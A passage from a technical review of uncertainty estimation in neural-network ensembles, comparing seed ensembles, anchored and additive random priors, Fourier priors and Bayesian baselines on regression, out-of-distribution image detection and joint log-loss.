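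To check the match on real data, Pearce and colleagues trained anchored ensembles on half of the Boston house-price data and measured the distance between the ensembles' predictions and those of the Gaussian process on the other half. They varied the width of the hidden layer from 4 to 1,024 units and the number of networks from 3 to 40. The distance shrank as either increased, but a small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 units.

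### A seed ensemble that did spread

Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) tested several ensembles in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* because an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment should rely on it only where the model's predictions are accurate. The agent therefore needs a measure that is higher where those predictions are wrong.

The test function is $y=x+\sin(4x)+\sin(13x)$, with 5,000 training inputs drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 2. The methods compared were a seed ensemble, an ensemble with additive priors, an ensemble with both additive priors and bootstrapping, and dropout. The networks came in three sizes: three hidden layers of 64 units, one layer of 2,048 units, and one layer of 64.

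With the deepest network, the members of the seed ensemble fitted the curve and disagreed widely outside the training interval, as did those of the ensembles with random priors. Abbas and colleagues repeated the test with other learning rates and found consistent results. The additive prior therefore had nothing to correct on this function, because the seed ensemble had not collapsed.

The networks with a single hidden layer couldn't fit the faster wiggles, and every ensemble of them made errors inside the training interval that didn't show up as disagreement among its members. This problem is separate from collapse, since the members have plenty of data there. Adding a prior is little help, as a simpler case shows. Suppose every member can compute only straight lines and the target is $x^2$. With enough data, each member finds the same best line, so they agree even though the line is wrong.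 If the prior is also a straight line, the trainable part cancels it completely. The trainable part couldn't cancel a wigglier prior, but the resulting disagreement would be unrelated to where the errors are.

Abbas and colleagues detected these errors with a noise term that each network learned alongside its prediction. Predicting more noise where the fit is poor can lower the network's loss, so the learned noise level rises where the model is too simple, even if the data contain no noise.

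They then used both signals, ensemble disagreement and learned noise, in Acrobot, a standard control task loosely based on a gymnast swinging on a high bar. The agent learned a model of the environment, simulated several steps ahead, and gave less weight to steps that looked uncertain. When the model had only four hidden units, the agent using ensemble disagreement did about as well early in training as the one using learned noise, but its performance later dropped sharply.

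In a separate run with 20 small networks, the correlation between disagreement and error weakened during training, which Abbas and colleagues attribute to members converging on similar wrong predictions. Throughout training, the two signals together tracked the error better than either did alone. None of the Acrobot agents had random priors, so this part of the study measures a weakness of seed ensembles but does not test whether priors would reduce it.

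### Why the plots disagree

The three one-dimensional tests differ in several ways at once.

| Test | Training data | Network | Seed ensemble outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | 11 points, ten with target 0 | 2 layers of 20 units, about 480 weights | Almost no disagreement |
| Pearce and colleagues | 20 points on a noisy sine | 1 layer of 1,000 units, about 3,000 weights | Varied, but overfitted |
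| Abbas and colleagues | 5,000 points on a fast wiggle | 3 layers of 64 units, about 8,500 weights | Large disagreement |

Network size alone can't explain why random seeds failed to produce different extrapolations in Osband and colleagues' test. Twenty units per layer are evidently enough to represent them, because the ensemble members with priors had trainable networks of the same small size and their predictions did spread. Size may still contribute, since the ensemble that collapsed had the smallest networks. A larger network has more ways to fit the same points, and in Pearce and colleagues' house-price test wider networks came closer to the Bayesian answer.

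The initial weights may matter more. Osband and colleagues start their networks from Glorot initialisation, which sets the size of the random weights from the widths of the layers. Biases commonly start at zero in such schemes. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so with one input variable the initial function is two straight lines that meet at $x=0$. Two training points on each side are enough to determine such a function, and the test has five on each side. In the theory for wide networks, a member disagrees with the others only to the extent that the training data fail to determine its initial function, so one would expect the disagreement to collapse almost completely on both sides.

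However, an additive prior with the same design would also consist of two straight lines, and the trainable part could cancel it just as easily. If zero biases explain the collapse of the seed ensemble, the priors must succeed for another reason, such as a larger scale or a different distribution of frozen weights.

A third possible explanation is that the targets are constant at the left-hand end of Osband and colleagues' data. In Abbas and colleagues' test, the curve is steep at both ends of the training interval, with a slope of about 10 at $x=-1$ and about 9 at $x=2$. If two members' slopes differ by 5% at the right-hand end, their predictions one unit further out differ by about 0.4. Where the targets are constant, the slope is zero, so a small relative error would not make the members' slopes differ.

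This fits the left side of the plot but not the right, where the target jumps from 0 to 5 within a distance of 0.2 and the members of the seed ensemble still agreed almost everywhere. It also doesn't follow from the wide-network theory, in which labels have no effect on disagreement. In narrow networks, labels do affect disagreement because the members' tangent kernels differ.

On this evidence, length of training is the weakest explanation for why a seed ensemble collapses. Abbas and colleagues trained for 300 passes through 5,000 points, Pearce and colleagues for 2,000 passes through 20, and both seed ensembles kept their variety. Long training does reduce variety when combined with a penalty on the weights. Pearce and colleagues have the clearest evidence for this, because they changed the penalty and kept the data and the network fixed. However, Osband and colleagues describe their seed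 ensemble only as trained from random initialisations, so a penalty probably didn't cause its collapse.

I think the initial functions are the most likely explanation because they account for both sides of the plot. This would be easy to test directly by keeping the eleven points and the small networks, but spreading the starting biases widely enough that some units switch on outside the data.

### Three clusters and a Fourier prior

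A team at ETH Zürich and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems released *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* in September 2026. The paper's regression study focuses mainly on the shape of the random function. The paper aims to build an agent that explores, but the regression study can be read independently.

The synthetic task draws a random smooth function on the interval from 0 to 10. The training data consist of three clusters of 50 noisy points, each within 0.1 of a randomly chosen centre, so most of the interval is empty. The team compared three groups of ten networks:

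- a bootstrapped ensemble, whose members have their own seeds and their own random weights on the data points;
- additive priors made from random ReLU networks, the usual choice since 2018;
- additive priors made from random cosine waves, which the paper calls randomized Fourier networks.

For the two groups with priors, the team trained the average prediction and the uncertainty separately. One network learned to predict the labels. Each prior member trained without labels, learning only to cancel its own frozen function at the training inputs, and whatever remained of that function elsewhere was the uncertainty. Training the prior members this way is the same as using the additive-prior method with every label set to zero.

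The members of the bootstrapped ensemble made nearly the same predictions between the clusters, as did those with ReLU priors, although the predictions there were inaccurate. The members with Fourier priors still disagreed, and their disagreement grew with distance from the data.

This is a further reason to doubt that network size determines whether an ensemble's predictions spread away from the data. Each member of the bootstrapped ensemble has two layers of 100 units, or about 10,400 weights. The largest network used by Abbas and colleagues was smaller, yet the predictions of their seed ensemble spread. However, Abbas and colleagues looked beyond the ends of one continuous stretch of data, whereas here the collapse occurred in gaps with data on both sides. Resampling could hardly have helped in those gaps, since a cluster that loses a third of its points still fixes the function at nearly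 the same place.

The team plotted samples of the random ReLU functions and found them approximately linear across the interval from 0 to 10. That explains the collapse, because two clusters are enough to fix a line's height and slope. If the biases are zero, the functions are exactly linear on this interval, because they bend only at zero.

A Fourier prior is a sum of $m$ cosine waves with random frequencies $\omega_i$ and random offsets $b_i$,

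$$p(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i\cdot x+b_i),$$

with $m=1{,}024$ here. The frequencies come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\ell$, and the offsets are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. The random offset gives the function a variance of 1 at every input. It also makes the correlation between two inputs depend only on their distance $d$:

$$\rho(d)=e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)}.$$

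The length scale $\ell$ therefore determines how far the effect of a training point extends. In the ideal case, cancelling the prior exactly at one point leaves a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho(d)^2}$ at distance $d$. For $\ell=1$ this is 0.80 at distance 1 and 0.99 at distance 2, so the ensemble keeps nearly all its disagreement in the middle of a wide gap. For $\ell=4$ it is only 0.25 at distance 1. A Fourier prior with a long length scale is close to a straight line over short distances and fails for the same reason as a ReLU prior.

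The methods differ less in AUROC on this task than in the plots. The ReLU prior scored 0.995 and the Fourier prior 0.997, against 0.931 for the bootstrapped ensemble. The ReLU members evidently disagreed slightly more in the gaps than at the clusters. That is enough for a near-perfect AUROC, even if the disagreement is far too small for the size of the errors. The correlation between disagreement and error separates the methods better. It was 0.393 for the ReLU prior, 0.410 for the bootstrapped ensemble, 0.596 for a Fourier prior with $\ell=0.25$ and 0.681 with $\ell=0.5$.

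### Eight data sets with a missing middle

The team then used eight real data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection long used for small regression tests. To create an unseen region, they sorted each data set by one input variable and removed the middle third before training. They held out a tenth of the remaining points as familiar test data. They repeated this ten times per data set, taking the input variables in turn. The table gives the AUROC for each data set and, in the last row, the average correlation between disagreement and error.

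| Data set | Bootstrapped ensemble | ReLU prior | Fourier prior, $\ell=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.762 | 0.869 | 0.924 |
| Energy | 0.896 | 0.816 | 0.847 |
| Kin8nm | 0.575 | 0.537 | 0.603 |
| Naval | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Power | 0.557 | 0.608 | 0.907 |
| Protein | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.779 |
| Wine | 0.532 | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Yacht | 0.922 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.844 |
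| Mean correlation with error | 0.304 | 0.177 | 0.176 |

The ReLU prior beat the bootstrapped ensemble on four data sets and lost on the other four, so its mean lead of 0.015 is no evidence of a general advantage. The Fourier prior beat the bootstrapped ensemble on seven of the eight, but its margin varied widely. The power-plant data account for about 40% of the difference in the means, and on Kin8nm all three methods are only slightly better than guessing. The length scale of 0.25 is also the best of the five the team tried, judged by the same AUROC.

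This AUROC compares familiar test points with *misfit* points, which are held-out points whose prediction error exceeds the 90th percentile of the errors on familiar data. It therefore excludes points in the missing third that a network predicts accurately, for example by interpolating smoothly across the gap. This is defensible because a warning about an accurate prediction is of little use, but the score then mixes whether an input is unfamiliar with whether the prediction is wrong. A method whose average prediction is poor in the gap may also be scored on a larger and easier set of misfit points than a method whose average is good.

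The ranking reverses when the methods are compared by how well their uncertainty correlates with their error. On the Energy dataset, the bootstrapped ensemble's disagreement had a correlation of 0.487 with the error, compared with 0.068 for the Fourier prior. This is probably because the priors are trained without labels, so they give the same uncertainty where the function is flat as where it is steep. Bootstrapped members fit the labels and disagree more where the labels are hard to fit.

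The synthetic task favours the Fourier prior on this measure because the task's random function, like the prior, varies at a similar rate everywhere. The team had no noise-free truth for the real data sets, so it measured error against the predictions of a network trained on the complete data set.

The first result matters for an agent that has to find places it has not visited. The second matters for an engineer who needs to know which predictions to distrust, and for that purpose neither additive prior improved on bootstrapping. Neither result shows how a seed ensemble without bootstrapping would have scored.

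### Log-loss on ordinary test points

Pearce and colleagues had run a comparison with deep ensembles on ten UCI data sets six years earlier. They followed an established protocol that randomly splits each data set into 90% for training and 10% for testing, so the test points come from the same distribution as the training data and there is no unseen region.

For regression, log-loss uses the probability density the ensemble gives to the true value. Lower is still better, but it can be negative because a density can exceed 1. The anchored ensembles have five members, and their predicted variance is the variance across members plus a constant for the noise in the labels.

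| Data set | Estimated noise variance | Deep ensemble | Anchored ensemble | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.0000001 | 1.38 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Naval | 0.0000001 | −5.63 | −7.17 | −10.05 |
| Yacht | 0.0000001 | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Kin8nm | 0.02 | −1.20 | −1.09 | −1.22 |
| Power | 0.05 | 2.79 | 2.83 | 2.80 |
| Concrete | 0.05 | 3.06 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Boston | 0.08 | 2.41 | 2.52 | 2.45 |
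| Protein | 0.5 | 2.83 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Wine | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Song | 0.7 | 3.35 | 3.60 | 3.62 |

The anchored ensemble was clearly ahead on the three data sets with almost no noise. It was also ahead on Concrete, but by less than the standard error of the deep ensemble's score. The deep ensemble was better on Kin8nm, Power, Protein and Song. The differences on Boston and Wine were within the standard errors. Pearce and colleagues suggest that uncertainty between data points matters more when the labels have little noise, and that anchoring captures this uncertainty well.

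The table can't isolate the effect of the anchors. Pearce and colleagues took the deep-ensemble scores from the original 2017 publication rather than retraining the ensembles, so the two columns also differ in tuning and training. The deep ensembles also learn a separate noise level for each input, while the anchored ensembles assume one level for the whole data set. Pearce and colleagues point out that this gives deep ensembles an advantage where noise is high.

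The same difference might contribute to the anchored ensembles' lead where noise is low, because almost all the predicted variance there must come from disagreement between members. A small ensemble sometimes estimates that disagreement badly, and log-loss penalizes such errors heavily. If the true variance is ten times the predicted one, the average penalty is $\tfrac12(10-1-\ln 10)\approx3.3$. Increasing the anchored ensemble from five members to ten improved the score from 0.96 to 0.52 on Energy and from 0.37 to 0.18 on Yacht. These changes are larger than most of the gaps between methods in the table.

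Pearce and colleagues themselves doubt the benchmark. They tested a single network with weight decay that gives every prediction the same variance, so it can't distinguish uncertain inputs from certain ones. It did badly on Boston and Yacht, but on Energy it scored 0.57, better than the five-member anchored ensemble, the deep ensemble and the Gaussian process. Such a method should fail a test of uncertainty, so its success on Energy suggests that log-loss on random splits mostly rewards accurate mean predictions and a sensible overall variance. The missing-middle design of 2026 is a better test of what random priors are for.

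He and colleagues (2020) compared ensembles under a shift between training and test data. They report that their corrected ensembles can outperform seed ensembles on OOD inputs in both regression and classification. In regression, the corrected ensembles differ from seed ensembles by adding a frozen function, training on labels with added random noise, and penalising movement away from the starting weights. Ensembles with ordinary randomised priors also use the noise and the penalty, so comparing the corrected ensembles with these, rather than with seed ensembles, isolates the effect of the added function.

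The earlier example with one training input shows how much that function can matter in very wide networks. With label noise of variance 0.1, the standard deviation at the test input is 0.87 for the seed ensemble, 0.88 for randomised priors at the scale of the initial weights, and 1.30 for the corrected ensemble.

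## Image classifiers shown unfamiliar images

An image has hundreds or thousands of input values, so researchers can't plot a classifier's predictions across a gap in its training data as they do in the regression experiments. Instead, they show the classifier images from another source and check whether its uncertainty rises. Three papers from 2020 used this test to compare random priors with deep ensembles, and all three report gains from random priors. The clearest results come from fully connected networks tested on small greyscale images. On images close to the training data, anchoring did no better than ordinary weight decay, and He and colleagues found no clear gain in distinguishing colour photographs.

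### What the usual test measures

The experimenter trains a classifier on one image set, such as the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images come either from a different collection, such as photographs of house numbers, or from classes left out of training. Images very different from the training set are called *far OOD* and similar ones *near OOD*. The experimenter computes an uncertainty score for every test image and measures how well the score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, usually with AUROC.

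The unfamiliar images need no labels, which makes the test cheap. But it also means that the test can't check whether the uncertainty matches the classifier's mistakes. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, work out which score would do best on it. By a classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is the ratio

$$s^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)},$$

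where $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$ is how common an image like $x$ is among the unfamiliar images and $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ is how common it is among the familiar ones. No other score catches more unfamiliar images at the same rate of false alarms.

The best score depends on which unfamiliar images the experimenter picked. If 10% of the familiar photographs and 50% of the unfamiliar ones are night scenes, a score that is high for night scenes and low for day scenes has an AUROC of 0.70. With the same classifier and training data, but an unfamiliar set with only 5% night scenes, that score has an AUROC of 0.475, which is worse than guessing.

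The class labels don't appear in the ratio. An ideal learner that has seen a million night scenes has close to zero epistemic uncertainty about them, but in the first case the ratio for night scenes is still 5, however many the learner has seen. A test on unfamiliar images therefore measures how well disagreement detects one particular set of images, and a good posterior might do badly on it.

### A score that never sees the labels

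In 2020, Ciosek and colleagues tested prior fitting on calibration and out-of-distribution detection in standard computer-vision tasks and reported that it outperformed deep ensembles. Their uncertainty score is the error of a network trained to match a fixed random network, so it doesn't use a classifier.

This experiment shows that a separate measure of novelty can beat the uncertainty of a seed ensemble. It doesn't show that a random prior makes classifiers disagree more on unfamiliar images, because it didn't compare an ensemble of classifiers with random priors to one without them.

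Prior fitting has an advantage in detecting unfamiliar images because its score, like the ideal score, doesn't depend on the labels. For example, a blurred photograph might show either a cat or a dog, and the training set might contain many like it. A classifier ensemble splits its prediction evenly between the two classes, so any score based on the entropy of the average prediction wrongly marks the photograph as unfamiliar. Prior fitting instead scores the photograph by the error of a network trained to imitate a random prior, and that error is small because the network was trained on many similar photographs.

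The advantage disappears when the user wants to know which predictions to distrust, because the classifier may be right about one of two equally novel images and wrong about the other.

The result is a little surprising because, in theory, prior fitting and seed ensembles should detect unfamiliar images equally well in very wide networks. The advantage must come from something the theory leaves out, such as limited width, cross-entropy training, or an ensemble score that includes noise.

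Ciosek and colleagues proved that their score never underestimates a Bayesian learner's uncertainty and showed that it converges to zero as the data grow. The first property alone is easy to satisfy, for example by giving every image a score of one million, but that score would be useless for detecting unfamiliar images.

### Confident predictions on clothing and other images

Pearce and colleagues compared actual ensembles of classifiers. They measured the share of confident predictions, with a threshold of 90%.

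With five members, an average of 0.9 requires the probabilities to sum to at least 4.5. Any four of them sum to at most 4, so every member must give the winning class a probability of at least 0.5. A single member that clearly disagrees therefore brings the prediction below the threshold, and the share of confident predictions also roughly measures how often the members confidently agree.

The table shows the results for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. The networks had three fully connected layers of 100 units, and each figure is a mean over five runs. The "edge" images are those closest to the training data.

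| Share of predictions at 90% confidence or more | One network, weight decay | Five networks, no penalty | Five networks, weight decay | Five networks, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 66.0% | 73.3% | 63.4% | 63.1% |
| Edge images | 58.4% | 58.1% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
| Distorted images | 42.9% | 36.4% | 34.2% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR photographs | 14.3% | 30.1% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 16.0% | 10.4% | 7.2% | 4.1% |
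| Noise | 36.4% | 4.5% | 14.3% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 86.8% | 89.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

The two ensembles with a penalty, one using weight decay and the other using anchors, are the best pair to compare. They have nearly the same accuracy and confidence on the training data, so lower confidence on all images can't explain the anchored ensemble's results. If every image with a top probability below 90% were flagged, both ensembles would flag about 37% of the training images. On noise, the weight-decay ensemble would flag 85.7% of the images and the anchored ensemble 99.4%. On CIFAR photographs, they would flag 88.5% and 93.5%. On the edge images, however, the anchored ensemble would flag slightly fewer, 54.8% compared with 57.1%.

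The anchored ensemble's lead over the ensemble without a penalty, the true seed ensemble, is harder to interpret. The unpenalized ensemble is more confident on every kind of image, including the training data. It would flag only 69.9% of the CIFAR photographs, but also only 26.7% of the training images. The anchored ensemble strikes a different balance between detections and false alarms, and measuring how much of its lead comes from better separation would require a full AUROC.

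On noise, the seed ensemble was confident less than a third as often as the ensemble with weight decay (4.5% against 14.3%), as the linear model would suggest, because a penalty towards zero removes the variety that random starts provide. But on CIFAR photographs the seed ensemble was confident more often (30.1% against 11.5%). Networks without a penalty can grow large weights and give extreme probabilities, so the seed ensemble's members are probably both more varied and individually more confident.

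On edge images, the anchored ensemble still gave at least 90% probability to a single class in 45% of cases. A likely reason is that near-OOD images like these activate the same features as the training images. The training data already constrain the weights attached to those features, so the anchors have little influence. Noise activates combinations of inputs that no training image contained, so the members' anchors have a large effect on the output.

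It's also unclear how confident the ensemble should be on distorted images. A distorted picture of a shoe may still be recognisable as a shoe, so a confident answer could be correct, but the measure still counts it against the ensemble.

Pearce and colleagues repeated the test on a network that judged whether film reviews were positive. On news reports from Reuters, the anchored ensemble was confident in 4.9% of cases, the weight-decay ensemble in 5.1% and the seed ensemble in 10.2%. Anchoring again helped most on some of the strangest inputs. On one kind of random text, the anchored ensemble was confident in only 0.9% of cases, compared with 5.5% for weight decay and 7.5% for the seed ensemble.

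Pearce and colleagues trained convolutional networks with about nine million weights on CIFAR-10, leaving out two classes, ships and dogs. A single network with weight decay was highly confident on 54% of the handwritten digits they showed it. They report that, much as in the other two tests, the anchored ensemble was generally the least confident, and the gap widened with distance from the training images. This result matters because the theoretical case for anchoring relies on features they could demonstrate only in small fully connected networks.

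### A gain on digits that did not carry over to photographs

He and colleagues compared five kinds of ensemble: the seed ensemble, two with ordinary randomised priors, and corrected versions of those two. One of the ordinary versions used the prior as an additive function, and the other used it as a pull towards the starting weights. In the corrected versions, each member also received an extra frozen function required by the theory of wide networks.

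The researchers treated classification as regression, training the networks with squared error to output a one for the correct class and zeros for the others. They converted the outputs to probabilities using a single temperature, which makes all the probabilities sharper or flatter, and fitted it on held-out familiar images. An ensemble therefore can't appear more uncertain just by flattening all its probabilities, because the temperature would sharpen them again.

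The first pair of data sets was MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and NotMNIST, which contains letters in the same format. The networks had two fully connected layers of 200 units, and the main comparison used ensembles of ten networks. For each confidence threshold, He and colleagues computed the share of wrong predictions among the test images classified with confidence above that threshold, counting every prediction on a letter as wrong.

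In a hypothetical test, an ensemble classifies 10,000 digits with a 2% error rate and 10,000 letters, all of which count as errors. If all the digits and 4,000 of the letters are above the confidence threshold, 4,200 of the 14,000 predictions are wrong, or 30%. If the ensemble is less confident about letters and only 1,500 are above the threshold, the error rate is 14.8%. This rate depends on the averaged prediction and on how many letters are in the mixture, and it doesn't directly measure disagreement among the ensemble's members.

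At a threshold of 0.6, the corrected ensembles had over 15% lower error than every other method, including ensembles with ordinary randomised priors, but they made about 0.2% more errors on the digits. The weaker result for ordinary priors is consistent with the theory, in which a prior at the scale of the initial weights adds almost nothing to the random variation that the seeds already supply. The improvement came from additional random variation of a particular size and shape.

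He et al. also calculated the exact answer for infinitely wide networks of this type. The larger corrected ensembles came close to it on both digits and letters, so the improvement on NotMNIST was probably not due to chance in training.

The second pair was CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The networks were convolutional, with ten layers and 100 channels. The corrected ensembles and the ordinary additive prior made the fewest errors on familiar images. There was no clear difference between the methods on the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, or in their distributions of entropy. On MNIST, by contrast, the priors slightly reduced accuracy but improved detection of unfamiliar images.

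In 2022, Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar split between MNIST and CIFAR-10 in small networks. Their design differed from the one He and colleagues used, so the split is less likely to come from some detail of that method.

There are at least two plausible reasons why fully connected ensemble members might disagree more about unfamiliar letters than convolutional members do about unfamiliar photographs. In a fully connected network, every pixel has its own weights, so a letter with ink in a normally blank corner brings out the random differences between members. A convolutional network applies each small filter at every position, to thousands of patches per photograph, so the data constrain the filter's weights much more tightly. An unfamiliar photograph also consists largely of familiar edges and patches of colour.

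The other explanation is the scale of the random function. He and colleagues tuned this scale for classification and found that it can trade performance on familiar images against performance on unfamiliar ones. They chose it from a small set of values that matched the spread of the untrained networks' outputs. A different value might have improved results on house numbers but lowered accuracy, as they saw with digits.

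The existing experiments can't separate the effect of network type from the effect of image type, because both research groups used fully connected networks for digits and convolutional ones for CIFAR-10. Training convolutional networks on digits, with the same priors and the same letters as unfamiliar images, would show whether the network type is responsible. The CIFAR-10 results of Pearce and colleagues suggest that it can't be the whole explanation, since anchoring made their convolutional ensembles more cautious. However, they measured the share of confident predictions without fitting a temperature to familiar images, and they didn't test a prior of the corrected kind.

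He and colleagues also found a trade-off between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data outside image classification. They trained ensembles to predict delays using the first 700,000 flight records of 2008, then tested them on later blocks of 100,000. The corrected ensembles did slightly worse than seed ensembles when the test flights resembled the training flights, but deteriorated less as the year went on. They acknowledge that their method may perform worse than seed ensembles where confident predictions do no harm.

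### Exact inference and confident answers

All of these tests assume that a good ensemble should be uncertain about unfamiliar images. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that this does not follow from Bayesian reasoning, because even exact Bayesian inference can leave epistemic uncertainty low far from the training data.

In the simplest case, a learner considers only two functions possible, $g$ and $h$, which give different answers at every input. Once data from $g$ rule out $h$, the learner can predict the correct answer at every input, including those it has never seen. Its certainty is justified given its assumptions, but its disagreement is zero for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, so its AUROC for telling them apart would be 0.5.

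A neural network can represent far more than two functions, so the example doesn't settle what happens in practice. But it does show that uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs comes from functions in the prior that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. For a neural network, the architecture and the distribution of the random weights determine whether the prior includes such functions.

D'Angelo and Henning found that Gaussian processes with a squared exponential kernel, the distance-based kernel that Fourier priors also have, show the behaviour people hope for. The uncertainty starts at the same level everywhere and falls only near training points, so it is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data's density.

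Under the kernel of a ReLU network, prior uncertainty varies from one input to the next, and correlations don't follow distance in any obvious way. If the network has no biases, its output scales with its input, so ensemble members that differ by 0.1 on a training image differ by only 0.05 on a copy at half the brightness. On a completely black image they all output zero and therefore agree, whether or not the training set contained anything so dark. An additive prior with the same architecture also scales with the input, so it doesn't prevent this.

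On a small two-dimensional data set, networks of finite width behaved much like infinitely wide ones. D'Angelo and Henning sampled from the finite networks' posteriors with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so a crude approximation is unlikely to explain the result. They also gave one network two distributions over its weights. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly.

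D'Angelo and Henning then trained an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer to separate two digits, using 1,000 examples labeled −1 and 1, and tested it on unfamiliar pictures of clothing. Some digit images in the test set got much higher uncertainty than some of the pictures of clothing. This is limited evidence of poor separation, because they compared the most uncertain digit with the least uncertain piece of clothing, and two groups can overlap at the extremes and still have a high AUROC. The comparison does show that exact inference doesn't guarantee a clean separation.

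Fourier priors address this objection directly for data with few dimensions, but probably not for raw images. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. If a familiar test picture differs from its nearest training picture by 0.1 in each of them, the distance between the two is about 5.5. With a length scale of 0.5, which worked well in one dimension, the prior's values at the two pictures would have practically zero correlation. The ensemble would then be as uncertain about new pictures of cats as about house numbers. A much longer length scale would avoid this, but might make the prior too smooth to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. D'Angelo and Henning expect the link between uncertainty and density to deteriorate badly as the number of dimensions increases.

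Detecting unfamiliar inputs also conflicts with generalising well. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with two priors. The prior made of periodic functions had a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the squared exponential kernel, although the two overlap given the spread between runs. The periodic prior confidently continued the pattern beyond the data, so it detects unfamiliar inputs poorly, but someone who knows that the pattern repeats would still prefer it. Similarly, a classifier that recognises a shoe at any angle should be confident about angles it has never seen.

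### What AUROC reveals about a prior

D'Angelo and Henning complain that researchers who introduce approximate Bayesian methods often test them on unfamiliar images, which gives the impression that the true posterior must be good at this task. Their examples include the paper by Ciosek and colleagues and an earlier one by D'Angelo.

A high AUROC may not show that an ensemble is close to the correct posterior. A random prior could make the ensemble approximate the posterior less accurately but detect unfamiliar images better. An ensemble can also match the posterior accurately and detect unfamiliar images poorly, if the posterior itself is confident about them. The right way to test whether random priors make an ensemble more Bayesian is to compare it with a Gaussian process in regression, or with the exact wide-network answer that He and colleagues calculated for MNIST.

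The objection matters less to someone who only wants to detect unfamiliar images, because they can choose whichever prior works best, even if nobody would defend it as a statement of belief. But which prior works best depends on the unfamiliar images used in the test. A prior tuned to tell CIFAR-10 from house numbers might fail on medical scans, and tuning it this way amounts to using unfamiliar images as training data.

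Since nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the training data, D'Angelo and Henning propose searching for inputs about which the model is certain and checking whether they look like the training data. An ensemble that is certain about a meaningless image has a problem, even if its AUROC is high on every standard data set. A random prior could be tested the same way, without having to choose unfamiliar images.

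### Plain ensembles in the 2026 benchmarks

Recent benchmarks use much larger networks than the comparisons of 2020. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a software library for uncertainty methods and test many of them with ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD images are photographs of textures, plants and animals.

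Deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single network at detecting far-OOD images, measured by average AUROC over three training runs. The evidential methods, which train one network to output its own uncertainty, were among the worst. A single network was highly competitive at refusing familiar images that it was likely to misclassify. On ImageNet, the benefit of deep ensembles is therefore clearer for spotting unfamiliar images than for spotting mistakes.

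None of the methods that Hofman and colleagues highlight in these results uses random priors. Paplhám and colleagues used the same library to benchmark fourteen methods. The eight they name in their description include deep ensembles, dropout and several single-network methods, but none with a random prior. It has therefore yet to be shown that a random prior that improves on seed ensembles for digits can also do so for large networks and photographs.

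Paplhám and colleagues also tested whether a method's epistemic uncertainty is high where the classifier does worse than the best possible predictor, which the usual test doesn't measure. They call this excess error "regret", which is different from the regret of an exploring agent. It can't be computed from ordinary data sets, because you can't tell from a single label how ambiguous an image is. CIFAR-10H makes the calculation possible by providing about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If thirty people call a picture a cat and twenty call it a dog, the best prediction is about 60% cat, and a classifier that gives 95% has a measurable excess error.

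With ResNet-18 networks, the fourteen methods' rankings by excess error and by AUROC on unfamiliar images were almost unrelated. The rank correlation was 0.18 with near-OOD images and 0.04 with far-OOD images, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Chance differences between training runs can't explain this, since the excess-error rankings from two seeds had a correlation of 0.93.

The size of the mismatch depends on the data and the loss. When Paplhám and colleagues measured excess error with other losses, the correlation on CIFAR-10H rose to between 0.22 and 0.53. For estimating apparent age from photographs of faces, the correlation was 0.64 for near-OOD and 0.47 for far-OOD images. The near-OOD and far-OOD rankings agreed closely with each other on CIFAR-10H (correlation 0.92).

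On the real regression data sets, Fourier priors also improved AUROC but not how well the ensemble members' disagreement tracked their errors. An image experiment that measures only AUROC would not detect this mismatch.

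## Joint predictions on the Neural Testbed and CIFAR-10

The image experiments scored each picture separately, and log-loss computed that way can't show whether an ensemble's members disagree. In 2021 and 2022, a group at DeepMind ran experiments that scored several predictions together. Additive priors clearly improved these joint scores but hardly changed the scores for single predictions.

### Ten draws at one input

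Suppose that an ensemble has two members, one certain that a coin always lands heads and the other certain that it always lands tails. In a second ensemble, both members give heads a probability of 50%. Each ensemble's average probability of heads is 50%, so its log-loss on the next toss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, however the coin lands.

Now suppose the coin lands heads ten times in a row. The joint prediction of an ensemble with $K$ members multiplies the probabilities within each member and then averages the products:

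$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p_k(y_t\mid x_t).$$

The opposed members' products are 1 and 0, so the ensemble gives the ten heads a probability of one half, and its log-loss is still 0.69. The undecided members' products are both $1/1024$, so the log-loss is 6.93.

Joint log-loss also penalizes disagreement that the outcomes don't support. If the opposed members give their preferred side 99% instead of 100%, and the coin lands heads five times and tails five times, their joint log-loss is 23.1, while the undecided pair's is still 6.93. Mutual information would be high for the opposed members in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the outcomes.

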